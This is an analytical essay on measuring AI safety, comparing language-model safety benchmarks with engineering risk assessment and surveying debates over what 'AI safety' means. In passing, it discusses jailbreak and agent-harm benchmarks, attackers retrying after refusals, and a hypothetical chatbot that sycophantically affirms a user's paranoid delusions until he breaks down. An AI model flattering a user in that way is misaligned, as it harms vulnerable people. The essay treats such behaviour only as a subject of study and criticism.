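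Each step resembles part of the risk assessment for the pressure vessel but leaves something out. The engineers began with a way people could die and estimated how often it would arise. Benchmark designers choose prompts to cover topics and usually weight every prompt equally. If 50 prompts are requests for insults and five are requests for nerve agents, insults have ten times the weight in the score, regardless of how often people request either.

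A benchmark usually scores the model's reply to a single message. It has no real users, so there is no exposure to estimate, even though exposure alone moved the vessel's requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The judge labels the reply instead of estimating the severity of harm, and the label "unsafe" can cover both a rude joke and a workable recipe for poison.

The resulting rate is the chance of a bad answer to a prompt from the list. Calculating the risk also requires the chance that somebody sends such a prompt, the chance that the answer helps them do damage, and the size of the damage.

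A safety score sometimes measures the software around a model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), but only because moderation software blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Among models scored on their own behaviour, results ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. An engineer would accept the filter, which protects people much as a relief valve does, but a customer who uses the same model through a service without the filter cannot rely on the 1.00. Scores also dropped across languages, by 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a safety score needs a stated language, just as a driver-assistance feature needs stated roads and weather.

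In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reran four benchmarks for agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools, on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though it does not distinguish between records at all.

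Another benchmark, AgentHarm, bases its score on how much of a harmful task the agent completes. It does not count refusals separately, so an agent that tries the task and fails also gets credit for safety. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, and it was among the weakest of them on a test of hard science questions. The score alone does not show how often it refused a task and how often it tried and failed.

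### A review of 210 benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, compared 210 safety benchmarks with the practice of risk engineers. They searched preprints and conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers that mention a benchmark and a safety-related keyword. They read and classified the benchmarks in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, at about 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. One author classified each benchmark and another checked the result.

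This procedure is better for finding recurring habits than for estimating how common they are. The keywords include fairness, bias and privacy, so the sample covers much more than refusal tests. Yu and colleagues describe their own counts as indicative.

They found that 170 of the benchmarks, or 81%, test only predefined risks, such as a fixed set of known jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new versions of a known type of failure. Five cover problems that machine learning researchers know well but seldom treat as safety problems, such as inputs unlike the training data. Only two look for unforeseen failures. A HAZOP like the one for the delivery vehicle starts from the design instead of a list of known failures.

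For 166 of the benchmarks, or 79%, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of severity, and 14 of these give principled grounds for their scale, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The other 22 rely on the authors' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. So only one benchmark in 15 has a justified scale for severity, one of the two components of risk in Guide 51.

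Fixed tests and pass marks can be useful even when they are predictable. Car makers drive new models into the same barrier at the same speed year after year, and people chose that test because they knew how occupants die in crashes. But Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

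### From a refusal rate to an exposure

Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for one of these gaps, the missing estimate of how often people make each type of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The first factor is the share of test prompts in a category that the model fails to refuse. The second is the share of real queries that fall into the category, taken from WildChat, a collection of about a million queries to chatbots. The product estimates the probability that a query is a harmful request of that type and that the model will answer it. The paper's main example uses the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, on the 2024 version of the AIR benchmark. The last column of this table applies the formula to each row as printed.

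| Category | Printed refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The main table's results for violence and sexual content do not follow from the formula because the table swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results but not their prevalences. The swap is clear from comparison with a longer table in the paper's appendix, where Haiku refuses 0.806 of the sexual prompts and 0.848 of the violent ones. The correct results are 0.194 × 0.0593 = 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.152 × 0.0079 = 0.0012 for violence. The main text also wrongly gives violence the higher figure.

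Their general point still holds after the correction. Haiku's failure rates in the four categories differ by a factor of about nine, but the estimated exposures differ by a factor of about a thousand, because people ask for sexual content much more often than about self-harm.

The formula still depends on the strong assumption that a model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the test prompts. Benchmark prompts tend to be plainly harmful, while real requests are often ambiguous. WildChat's users are also not a random sample of the public, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The formula gives the frequency of bad answers but not their severity, so it cannot show whether the many bad answers about sex matter more than the few about self-harm.

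One paper accounts for severity by estimating what copyright failures might cost a service with 1,000 daily users who send ten queries each. It multiplies 3.65 million queries a year by the share that look like jailbreaks (1%), the rate at which jailbreaks got copyrighted material out of GPT-4 Turbo (0.6%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (0.2%) and typical damages of $31,591, for a total of roughly $10,000 a year. Several inputs are substitutes for the real figures; most jailbreaks, for instance, have nothing to do with copyright. But a critic can replace an input that looks wrong, which isn't possible with a refusal rate alone.

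Counting exposure can also change what a safety score measures. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health, in which OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both responded inadequately in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health authority deciding where to act first would want the burden, while a parent choosing between the two models would want the rate of inadequate responses. That rate is based on labels from a language model, which agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items.

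### What a perfect score supports

Suppose that a model declines all 500 prompts in a benchmark. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, since 500 prompts can easily miss a rare failure. If the model fails on each prompt with probability p, and the prompts are independent, the chance of a clean run over n prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of no failures in n prompts falls to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. For 500 prompts it is 0.6%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. The perfect score therefore supports a claim no stronger than "below 0.6% on prompts like these". A claim of "below 0.01%" would require 30,000 prompts without a failure.

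In the appendix by Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet refused every self-harm prompt, so its calibrated frequency appears as 0.00000. The refusal rates in that column are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the category has about 90 prompts. If so, the upper bound on Sonnet's failure rate is about 3.3%, and the bound on its calibrated frequency is 0.000016. Haiku apparently failed on two of the 90, and its estimate of 0.000011 is below Sonnet's bound, so there are too few prompts to show that Sonnet is safer than Haiku in this category.

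Real prompt lists are also less informative than their length suggests. Suppose 500 prompts consist of 50 requests, each worded ten ways. If a model that refuses one wording usually refuses the other nine, the test is closer to 50 trials, and the bound is closer to 6%.

Someone who wants a harmful answer chooses his wording rather than sending a random prompt, and he tries again when the model refuses. At a failure rate of 0.6%, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker would do better because he learns from each refusal.

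### Why prompts are not hours

Engineers do the same calculation in hours for a function that runs continuously. To support a claim of fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, they need 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years. A thousand copies running in parallel, each with different inputs, would need about 3.4 years.

Converting a model's failure rate per prompt to a rate per hour requires the number of requests per hour, because a model can fail only when a request arrives. Butler and Finelli do a similar conversion for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a flight program reads its inputs ten times a second and must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing over a ten-hour flight, it may fail on no more than about three inputs in 10¹⁵.

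Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 0.6% of harmful requests. With the same model and benchmark score, a service that receives 1,000 such requests an hour will give six harmful answers an hour, while a service that receives one such request a month will give one harmful answer in about 14 years. A harmful answer is also not the same event as a dangerous failure in IEC 61508, since most of the harm depends on what the user does next.

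Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, concluded that nobody could demonstrate such extreme reliability by testing. Running ten copies of the flight system until one failed would take about 114,000 years on average. Finding and fixing faults during testing did not help much. For one experimental program, they projected that the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the target would take 340,000 years to appear.

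Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by calculating what an observer should believe. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at one half. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must therefore see a billion such hours first or start with very strong reasons for confidence. A developer's good record gives only limited support for such confidence. After n successes in n projects, the expected chance of success in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five.

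A repair can introduce a new fault, so evidence from before the repair does not fully carry over. For example, if a developer retrains a language model after discovering a jailbreak, the prompts that the old version handled safely are weaker evidence about the new version.

If a model fails on 1% of harmful prompts and a separate filter also misses 1%, both will fail on one prompt in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this assumption does not hold for programs written by separate teams. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the next is more likely than average to fail on it too. A prompt in an obscure dialect might well get past both the model and the filter.

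Both papers concern extreme reliability targets, and few people claim aircraft-grade reliability for a chatbot. Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing works for modest targets, provided the test cases represent real use. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

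Language models also have a testing advantage over flight software. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to their one-in-a-billion target would take over a million years at ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for a system that gets one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A model that seldom receives dangerous requests, and that testers can give millions of prompts, is a little like that slow system. The difficulty is then in judging whether each answer was acceptable. If the judge regularly overlooks some type of harmful answer, more prompts won't reveal it.

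### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score can also rise without any work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of test scores that varies most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score means safer. They used a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

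| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Decides alike whatever a person's age, gender or race | 0.33 |
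| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists the attacks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at 0.675 on average, so the first four benchmarks in the table follow capability as closely as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues found this for around half of the benchmarks they examined. A company can raise its score on these benchmarks simply by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety.

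Scores on refusal tests mostly do not rise with a model's capability. Resistance to jailbreaks had a weak negative correlation with capability for all three attacks tested on language models, so a company could not improve it by scale alone.

An engineer would find the charge rather strange. If new cameras let a car detect pedestrians sooner, the car is safer, even if the cameras also make it drive better. Ren and colleagues define AI safety as research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements", which would exclude the cameras. Their definition is meant to settle what safety researchers should work on, given that capability will improve anyway, not whether a product's risk is acceptable. They also argue that capability makes some accidents rarer but misuse more dangerous, as the figure for biological weapons suggests. A model's TruthfulQA score can therefore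 rise while its total risk also rises.

Readers raised two main objections when the researchers presented the study in a post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. The first was that the correlations reflect the history of the models as much as the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. If developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. The second objection was that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations show no intrinsic or causal connection and might not persist, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which problems will remain as models grow.

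The other objection was that correlation doesn't measure how large the differences between scores are. If all models score between 70 and 71, a company has very little to advertise, even if the scores correlate perfectly with capability. The researcher largely accepted this too.

Later work supports the first objection. Wang and colleagues measured the share of harmless records in R-Judge that a model recognises as harmless. Across their first nine models, this share had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, but with 20 models the correlation was 0.16. Another R-Judge measure, which gives equal weight to harmless and unsafe records, still had a correlation of 0.71. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared with 18. The study by Ren and colleagues is more reliable than a comparison of seven models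 because it had 26 chat models, but its figures still depend on the choice of models and scoring rule.

Wang and colleagues also found that R-Judge, AgentHarm and a third benchmark, InjecAgent, rank the same 18 models in different orders. A developer choosing a model therefore cannot substitute one agent-safety score for another. AgentHarm agreed fairly well with a separate jailbreak test (0.72, after adjusting for general knowledge). This is expected, because both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests.

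*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take harmful actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. It measures capability with LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes for the answer they prefer. Within the previous 18 months, Ren and colleagues had used the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as a benchmark of alignment and argued that it mostly tracked capability.

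### Safety inside and outside the model

Even a perfect test's refusal rate would describe only the model, and engineers deny that software is safe or unsafe by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar position by considering misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on facts outside the request, which the model does not have and an attacker will not supply. Any rule for refusing will therefore let some harmful requests through, block some harmless ones, or both.

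Their main example is phishing, where a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a malicious page. The email may only say that a deadline is near and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never receives. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Existing defences that act later, such as scanners that check incoming mail and lists of dangerous addresses, work better. If this is right, a refusal benchmark measures how a model handles requests that look harmful, but not the damage done with requests that look ordinary.

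Narayanan and Kapoor make this claim mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents or biased output. They accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so a model should refuse to produce it. They say "the answer is always yes" when a test asks whether a model can be misused, but they still want developers to attack their own models for early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

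*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) addresses the same problem by proposing to supply the missing facts through verification of who the user is, for example by an employer or university. A virologist could then get answers that a stranger could not. This would make refusals more accurate, but the improvement would come from a check outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

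In the most direct reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way do not help anyone choose. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list where a developer can set limits: the training data, the model's learned parameters, and the filters on inputs and outputs. The choice matters most when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because users can then remove the filters but will find it harder to add knowledge the model never acquired.

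Leaving knowledge out of a model, like refusing requests, deprives honest biologists of it too. But Narayanan and Kapoor have already accepted that losing some harmless uses is sometimes worthwhile. In a note added after publication, they discuss intimate images made without the subject's consent. A model cannot tell whether the subject consented, so by their argument it cannot refuse only the harmful requests. They still call a blanket refusal to generate nudes "a worthwhile tradeoff", because people lose less by it than they would by a ban on writing emails. The disagreement with O'Keefe is then about how much harmless use each restriction would prevent, which will differ by type of request.

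The probability that the pressure vessel's valve will fail on demand, under stated conditions, is a property of the valve. Engineers need this figure to calculate the plant's risk, even though the valve, like a language model, is not safe by itself. A chatbot's refusal rate could be used in the same way. Somebody would first have to analyse the whole service, decide which requests the model must refuse and how often it may fail, and work out what the other layers of protection will catch. The benchmark would then test the model against a requirement, which most published scores do not do.

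The phishing example also assumes a model that writes one email and stops. An agent that builds the false page, sends the emails and collects the passwords has access to most of the missing facts, so it is more reasonable to expect it to refuse. But a careful criminal could divide the work among several sessions that each look innocent. For such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest reviewing accounts after the fact, since an analyst who can see hundreds of queries from one customer has far more evidence than a model that sees one.

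## How the meaning of AI safety has widened

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set much of the field's early technical agenda. It covers accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. For example, a cleaning robot might break a vase on its way to the dirt, or try something dangerous while it is still learning. Amodei and colleagues treated protection against malicious people as a separate, though closely related, field, as Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) point out in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. A chatbot that helps a criminal write phishing emails would therefore have fallen outside the paper's subject.

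By 2023, official documents on AI safety covered a wider range of harms. The discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit, an international meeting in Britain, listed misuse, loss of control and societal harms, including bias and disruption of the labour market. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government for an "expansive" definition and counted poor labour practices in the AI supply chain as a safety matter. In 2024, researchers proposed that safety benchmarks also test language models for hate speech and for their effect on users' "emotional wellbeing". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, collect these examples and argue that they form a pattern.

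### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the way words about harm come to cover more over time. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" to mean intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful child. Later they also used it for single or unintended acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep because the word now covers milder cases. Its extension to adults at work and messages online is what he calls horizontal creep, because these are new kinds of case.

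Fearnley and Habli apply the idea to safety in four steps:

1. In engineering, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment.
2. People who write about AI now also use "safety" for systemic injustice and for existential risk, which are different kinds of harm (horizontal creep).
3. They also use it for effects on mood and mental wellbeing that are milder than the injuries engineers usually consider (vertical creep).
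4. The technology itself is a large part of the cause, because AI systems can do kinds of harm that older machines could not.

They give three reasons for starting from the engineering definition. Many authors already describe AI safety as an extension of safety engineering. Standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 use the definition, and they apply to machines that increasingly contain AI. Engineers also agree on what the word means, at least at a high level.

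Fearnley and Habli use "systemic injustice" to mean harm to whole communities through the way a society works, as when hiring software puts applicants of one race at a disadvantage. They say engineers were never indifferent to such harm but treated it as secondary. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Fearnley and Habli call it a new kind of concern because it includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create anything of value.

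The third step depends on where the old threshold was. Fearnley and Habli's baseline already includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma, so they count only milder effects as creep. One of their examples is the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits certain manipulative systems likely to cause "physical or psychological harm" but does not define psychological harm. Some legal scholars want courts to read the term broadly. Fearnley and Habli suggest that concern for vulnerable people is lowering the threshold, since a conversation that mildly upsets most users could seriously affect a few.

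The papers do not assess whether the widening is good or bad overall. One gain is that developers look for more of the ways a system can hurt people, including harms that lead to other harms. Another is that a safety case has to specify which harms it covers, and to whom, because readers can no longer assume that "safety" refers only to physical injury. This second gain is less certain, because developers can also leave the word vague.

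The drawbacks of the wider meaning come mostly from making the word cover too much. John Tasioulas, then director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit stretched safety to "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the American agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination and protect people from layoffs. The widening has also brought together researchers who distrust each other, particularly over existential risk. Fearnley and Habli add that if fairness is part of safety, it becomes harder to see when a developer has traded one for the other.

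### Is engineering a fair baseline?

The engineering definition is a more natural starting point for software in cars and hospital equipment, where the standards already apply, than for the research field called AI safety, which has other origins too. According to Lin and colleagues, early discussion in the mid-2000s was about hypothetical machines far more capable than people and how to keep them beneficial. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, write that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". They quote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, on systems whose incentives "catastrophically conflict with what we actually want". For these researchers, extinction was part of the original meaning. If we take their usage as the baseline instead of the engineering definition, the word has widened in the opposite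 direction, from human extinction to lesser harms such as rude chatbot replies.

Concept creep is also a claim about change over time. Haslam could compare what psychologists called bullying in the 1970s with what they called bullying decades later. Fearnley and Habli mostly compare engineers' definitions with what AI researchers and governments write now, so part of the difference they find may exist because the two groups never shared a definition. They acknowledge in a footnote that their account includes both changes over time and differences between groups.

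Whether some of their examples count as creep also depends on how one reads the engineering definition. Guide 51 counts damage to people's health as harm and sets no minimum severity, so it could already include depression. Engineers have always counted deaths, and extinction is in one respect the most severe case because it would kill everyone. The cause, a system pursuing goals of its own, would be new to an engineer, and so would the lack of any record for estimating how likely extinction is. Injustice is the clearest case of horizontal creep, because a bank's software can refuse loans unfairly without injuring anyone or breaking anything.

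Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh provide the most systematic evidence for a link with engineering. In November 2023 they searched two research databases, followed up citations from influential papers, and kept 383 of the nearly 2,800 papers they found. They sorted these into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues the work of older safety fields and needs a pluralistic definition that does not exclude people who do not share the concern about extinction.

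The review searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align". The term "robust" will turn up papers on noisy data, although the review kept only papers that stated a need for safe AI. It also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed work was broad by 2023. It is weaker evidence that this work has a common origin, since researchers in two fields can both worry about reliability without one field having grown out of the other.

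### Harm prevention or catastrophe

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a research project should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, work on bias, privacy and misinformation belongs to the field as much as work on rogue machines does. The definition excludes research with other aims, such as a study of whether a government may legitimately use an algorithm to make decisions, or a project to give citizens new forms of political representation, which aims to do good rather than to reduce harm.

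One of their two tests for a definition is whether it explains what the field's typical projects have in common. They argue that a definition restricted to catastrophe does badly on this test, because most technical work applies to small and large harms alike. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in its training data. A definition restricted to engineering methods would leave out proposals to license large models and theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

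The second test is whether a definition helps to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine one research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and others that do the same but consider only catastrophes or only engineering. The unrestricted community does best, which nearly follows from the setup, because a restriction cannot improve a choice that was already correct. But real funding committees cannot reliably compare a study of biased hiring with a study of deceptive machines, and a narrower field may build up deeper expertise than a broad one.

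Researchers who reserve the word "safety" for catastrophe argue from the size of the stakes. The physicist Max Tegmark said in a 2023 interview, quoted in Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026), that once we are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". A separate name also helps people who study machines that might resist control find one another's work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that if preventing catastrophe is worth the most, it will come first in their broad field too, without automatic priority, though they suspect it would not. They also object that, under the narrow definition, two papers could report the same experiment and only the one that mentions future catastrophe would count as safety.

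Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as a field of research, whereas safety in Guide 51 is a condition that a product can be in. A paper can therefore count as safety research by their definition without showing that anything is safe. Much of the argument over which topics belong to AI safety is irrelevant to whether a given product's risk is acceptable.

### Safety and security

The meaning of safety also widened to include misuse, which engineers usually treat as a matter of security. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, for instance, includes preventing people from using AI "for nefarious purposes". Lin and colleagues want to restore the engineers' distinction between accidents and attacks, which is based on intent. They compare it to sending a message. If the line is noisy, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which Bob can use to detect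 accidental errors. But Eve can alter the message and calculate a new checksum, so Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key to protect against her.

Engineers class a road sign that a network misreads in fog as a safety problem, and a sign that somebody has altered to make the network misread it as a security problem. The two kinds of problem call for different tools but affect each other. Someone who hacks into a driverless car can make it crash, and a chatbot that accepts its input too readily is easier to attack. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) noticed that machine learning papers often use "safety" loosely to mean resistance to attackers, though they include defences against attackers in their own list of safety methods.

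Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "not all safety is the same"), borrows a different test from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby. Under this test, safety concerns what the system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns what the surroundings may do to the system. The two tests give different results when a criminal asks a chatbot for malicious software and it complies without being tricked. The harm is intentional, so it is a security matter for Lin and colleagues, but it is a safety matter under Bloomfield and Rushby's test because nobody has damaged the chatbot and the harm goes from the system to the world. Refusal benchmarks contain many requests of this kind.

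Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, is mainly concerned with Chinese, in which one word, *anquan* (安全), means both safety and security. "AI safety" and "AI security" translate to the same phrase, and "safety–security co-assurance", a method for assessing the two together, becomes "*anquan*–*anquan* co-assurance". Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word already used for the protection of people and buildings, for security.

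Zhao gives the example of a driverless car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every hazardous situation they identified. An attacker could undermine that argument by getting past the check on software updates and changing how sensitive the car's perception is. Reviewers who read only of an "*anquan* problem" might ask for a better hazard analysis and forget to ask about attackers.

The strongest objection, as Zhao acknowledges, is that the old usage is fixed in Chinese laws, standards and textbooks. Zhao would keep those names and introduce the new word in new papers, with the official term beside it. Zhao answers the complaint that *anbao* does not sound like computing by noting that "firewall" and "sandbox" once did not either. Zhao offers no evidence that the shared word has caused mistakes in practice. English speakers have two words and still mix them up, so a second Chinese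 word would make the distinction easier to express but would not ensure that people made it.

### One case under several definitions

Suppose a man begins to suspect his neighbours of poisoning his water. He talks to a chatbot about it every night for six weeks. The chatbot, which its developers trained partly on users' approval, agrees with him and helps him look for evidence. He becomes anxious and stops seeing his friends. In the sixth week he has a psychotic breakdown and goes to hospital. The table shows how each definition applies to this hypothetical case.

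| Definition | Is it a safety matter? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | Yes, at the latest from the breakdown | A psychotic illness is damage to his health, and lasting anxiety may be too |
| Fearnley and Habli's engineering baseline | Yes, from the breakdown | Severe psychological injury counts, but anxiety does not |
| The widened sense that includes wellbeing | Yes, from the first weeks | Anxiety and isolation count |
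| Accidents, as in *Concrete Problems* | Yes | Nobody intended the harm, and it came from the way the developers trained the chatbot |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Yes, for research on preventing it | The research aims to reduce harm from AI |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Yes | Their pluralistic field includes harm from current systems |
| Catastrophic risk only | No | One man's illness is not a catastrophe |
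| Lin and colleagues | Yes, as safety rather than security | There was no attacker |

A researcher who studies only catastrophes might still be interested in the chatbot, because a system that learns to please people instead of telling them the truth could be dangerous on a larger scale. The researcher would then study the man's case as evidence of that danger rather than for its own sake.

A "yes" in the table means only that the harm counts. To call the chatbot unsafe in the engineering sense, someone would also have to estimate how often it contributes to a breakdown that would not otherwise have happened, and judge whether society should tolerate that rate. If this happened to one user in a million each year, a service with 500 million users would contribute to 500 breakdowns a year. None of the newer definitions includes a threshold for deciding whether that is too many.

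### Counting safety papers

Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. They found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers), 160 in 2023 (1.5%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when safety overtook ethics (6.0%).

The counts depend on the definition of safety that Silva and Oduro gave the models. It covered papers about understanding very capable systems, keeping them to their intended goals, or preventing misuse and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because it resembles the one in leading developers' safety policies and so affects which risks companies act on. Discrimination and privacy mostly went under ethics, and general robustness went under reliability. Their models labelled as safety only 27% of the 1,882 safety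 papers in an earlier study by Roytburg and Miller, which used a broader definition.

The definition probably also affects the growth. Under it, protecting an image classifier against attack counts as reliability, while protecting a language model counts as safety. A researcher who moved from the first to the second between 2020 and 2025 would have started to count as a safety researcher without changing their aims.

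Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% rely on automated metrics such as benchmark scores, compared with 69% of ethics papers. A paper could have several kinds of evidence, but only 0.8% of the safety papers draw on systems in actual use, where engineers get much of their evidence about how often things fail.

About 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from the rules, which define ethics as research on harm to people and do not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone. The models also recorded the vocabulary of each abstract, which avoids some of this circularity. Of 254 papers with race as a substantial topic, only three describe racial harm in the language of safety. On this subject at least, the conference papers show little of the widening that Fearnley and Habli found in policy documents.

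Silva and Oduro argue that whether a harm is called "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is. They warn against reading their study as a call for safety researchers to simply absorb work on race on their own terms. They are therefore more cautious about merging AI safety and AI ethics than Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who think AI companies should not have separate teams for the two.

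The study also found that few safety papers are mainly about catastrophe. Only 28, or 1.3%, focus mainly on controlling untrusted models, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. This is a low estimate of interest in catastrophe, since the study gave each paper one main topic and left out workshops, company reports and forums. Concern about catastrophe may also motivate many papers on interpretability or training.

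A company's public language can be even narrower. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025.

| Word | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
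| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the articles contain "ethics" or a related word. The article that uses the word most announces a new compliance officer, whose previous job title included it. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mention ethics in the text. The word is more common in OpenAI's research publications, where 17% use it, often in work written with outside authors.

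Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into safety and increasingly leaves out the vocabulary of ethics. The counts do not show a decline, because the word "ethics" hardly appeared on the company's website in any year and appeared most often in 2024. An article can also discuss bias or fairness without mentioning ethics, and yearly totals rise when the company publishes more.

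Word counts do not show what a word meant. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly in the reinforcement learning sense, and 122 times in 2024, when it increasingly referred to regulation and terms of use. Some of the 121 uses of "safe" and "safety" in 2019 are part of the name Safety Gym.

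## Alignment compared with requirements and validation

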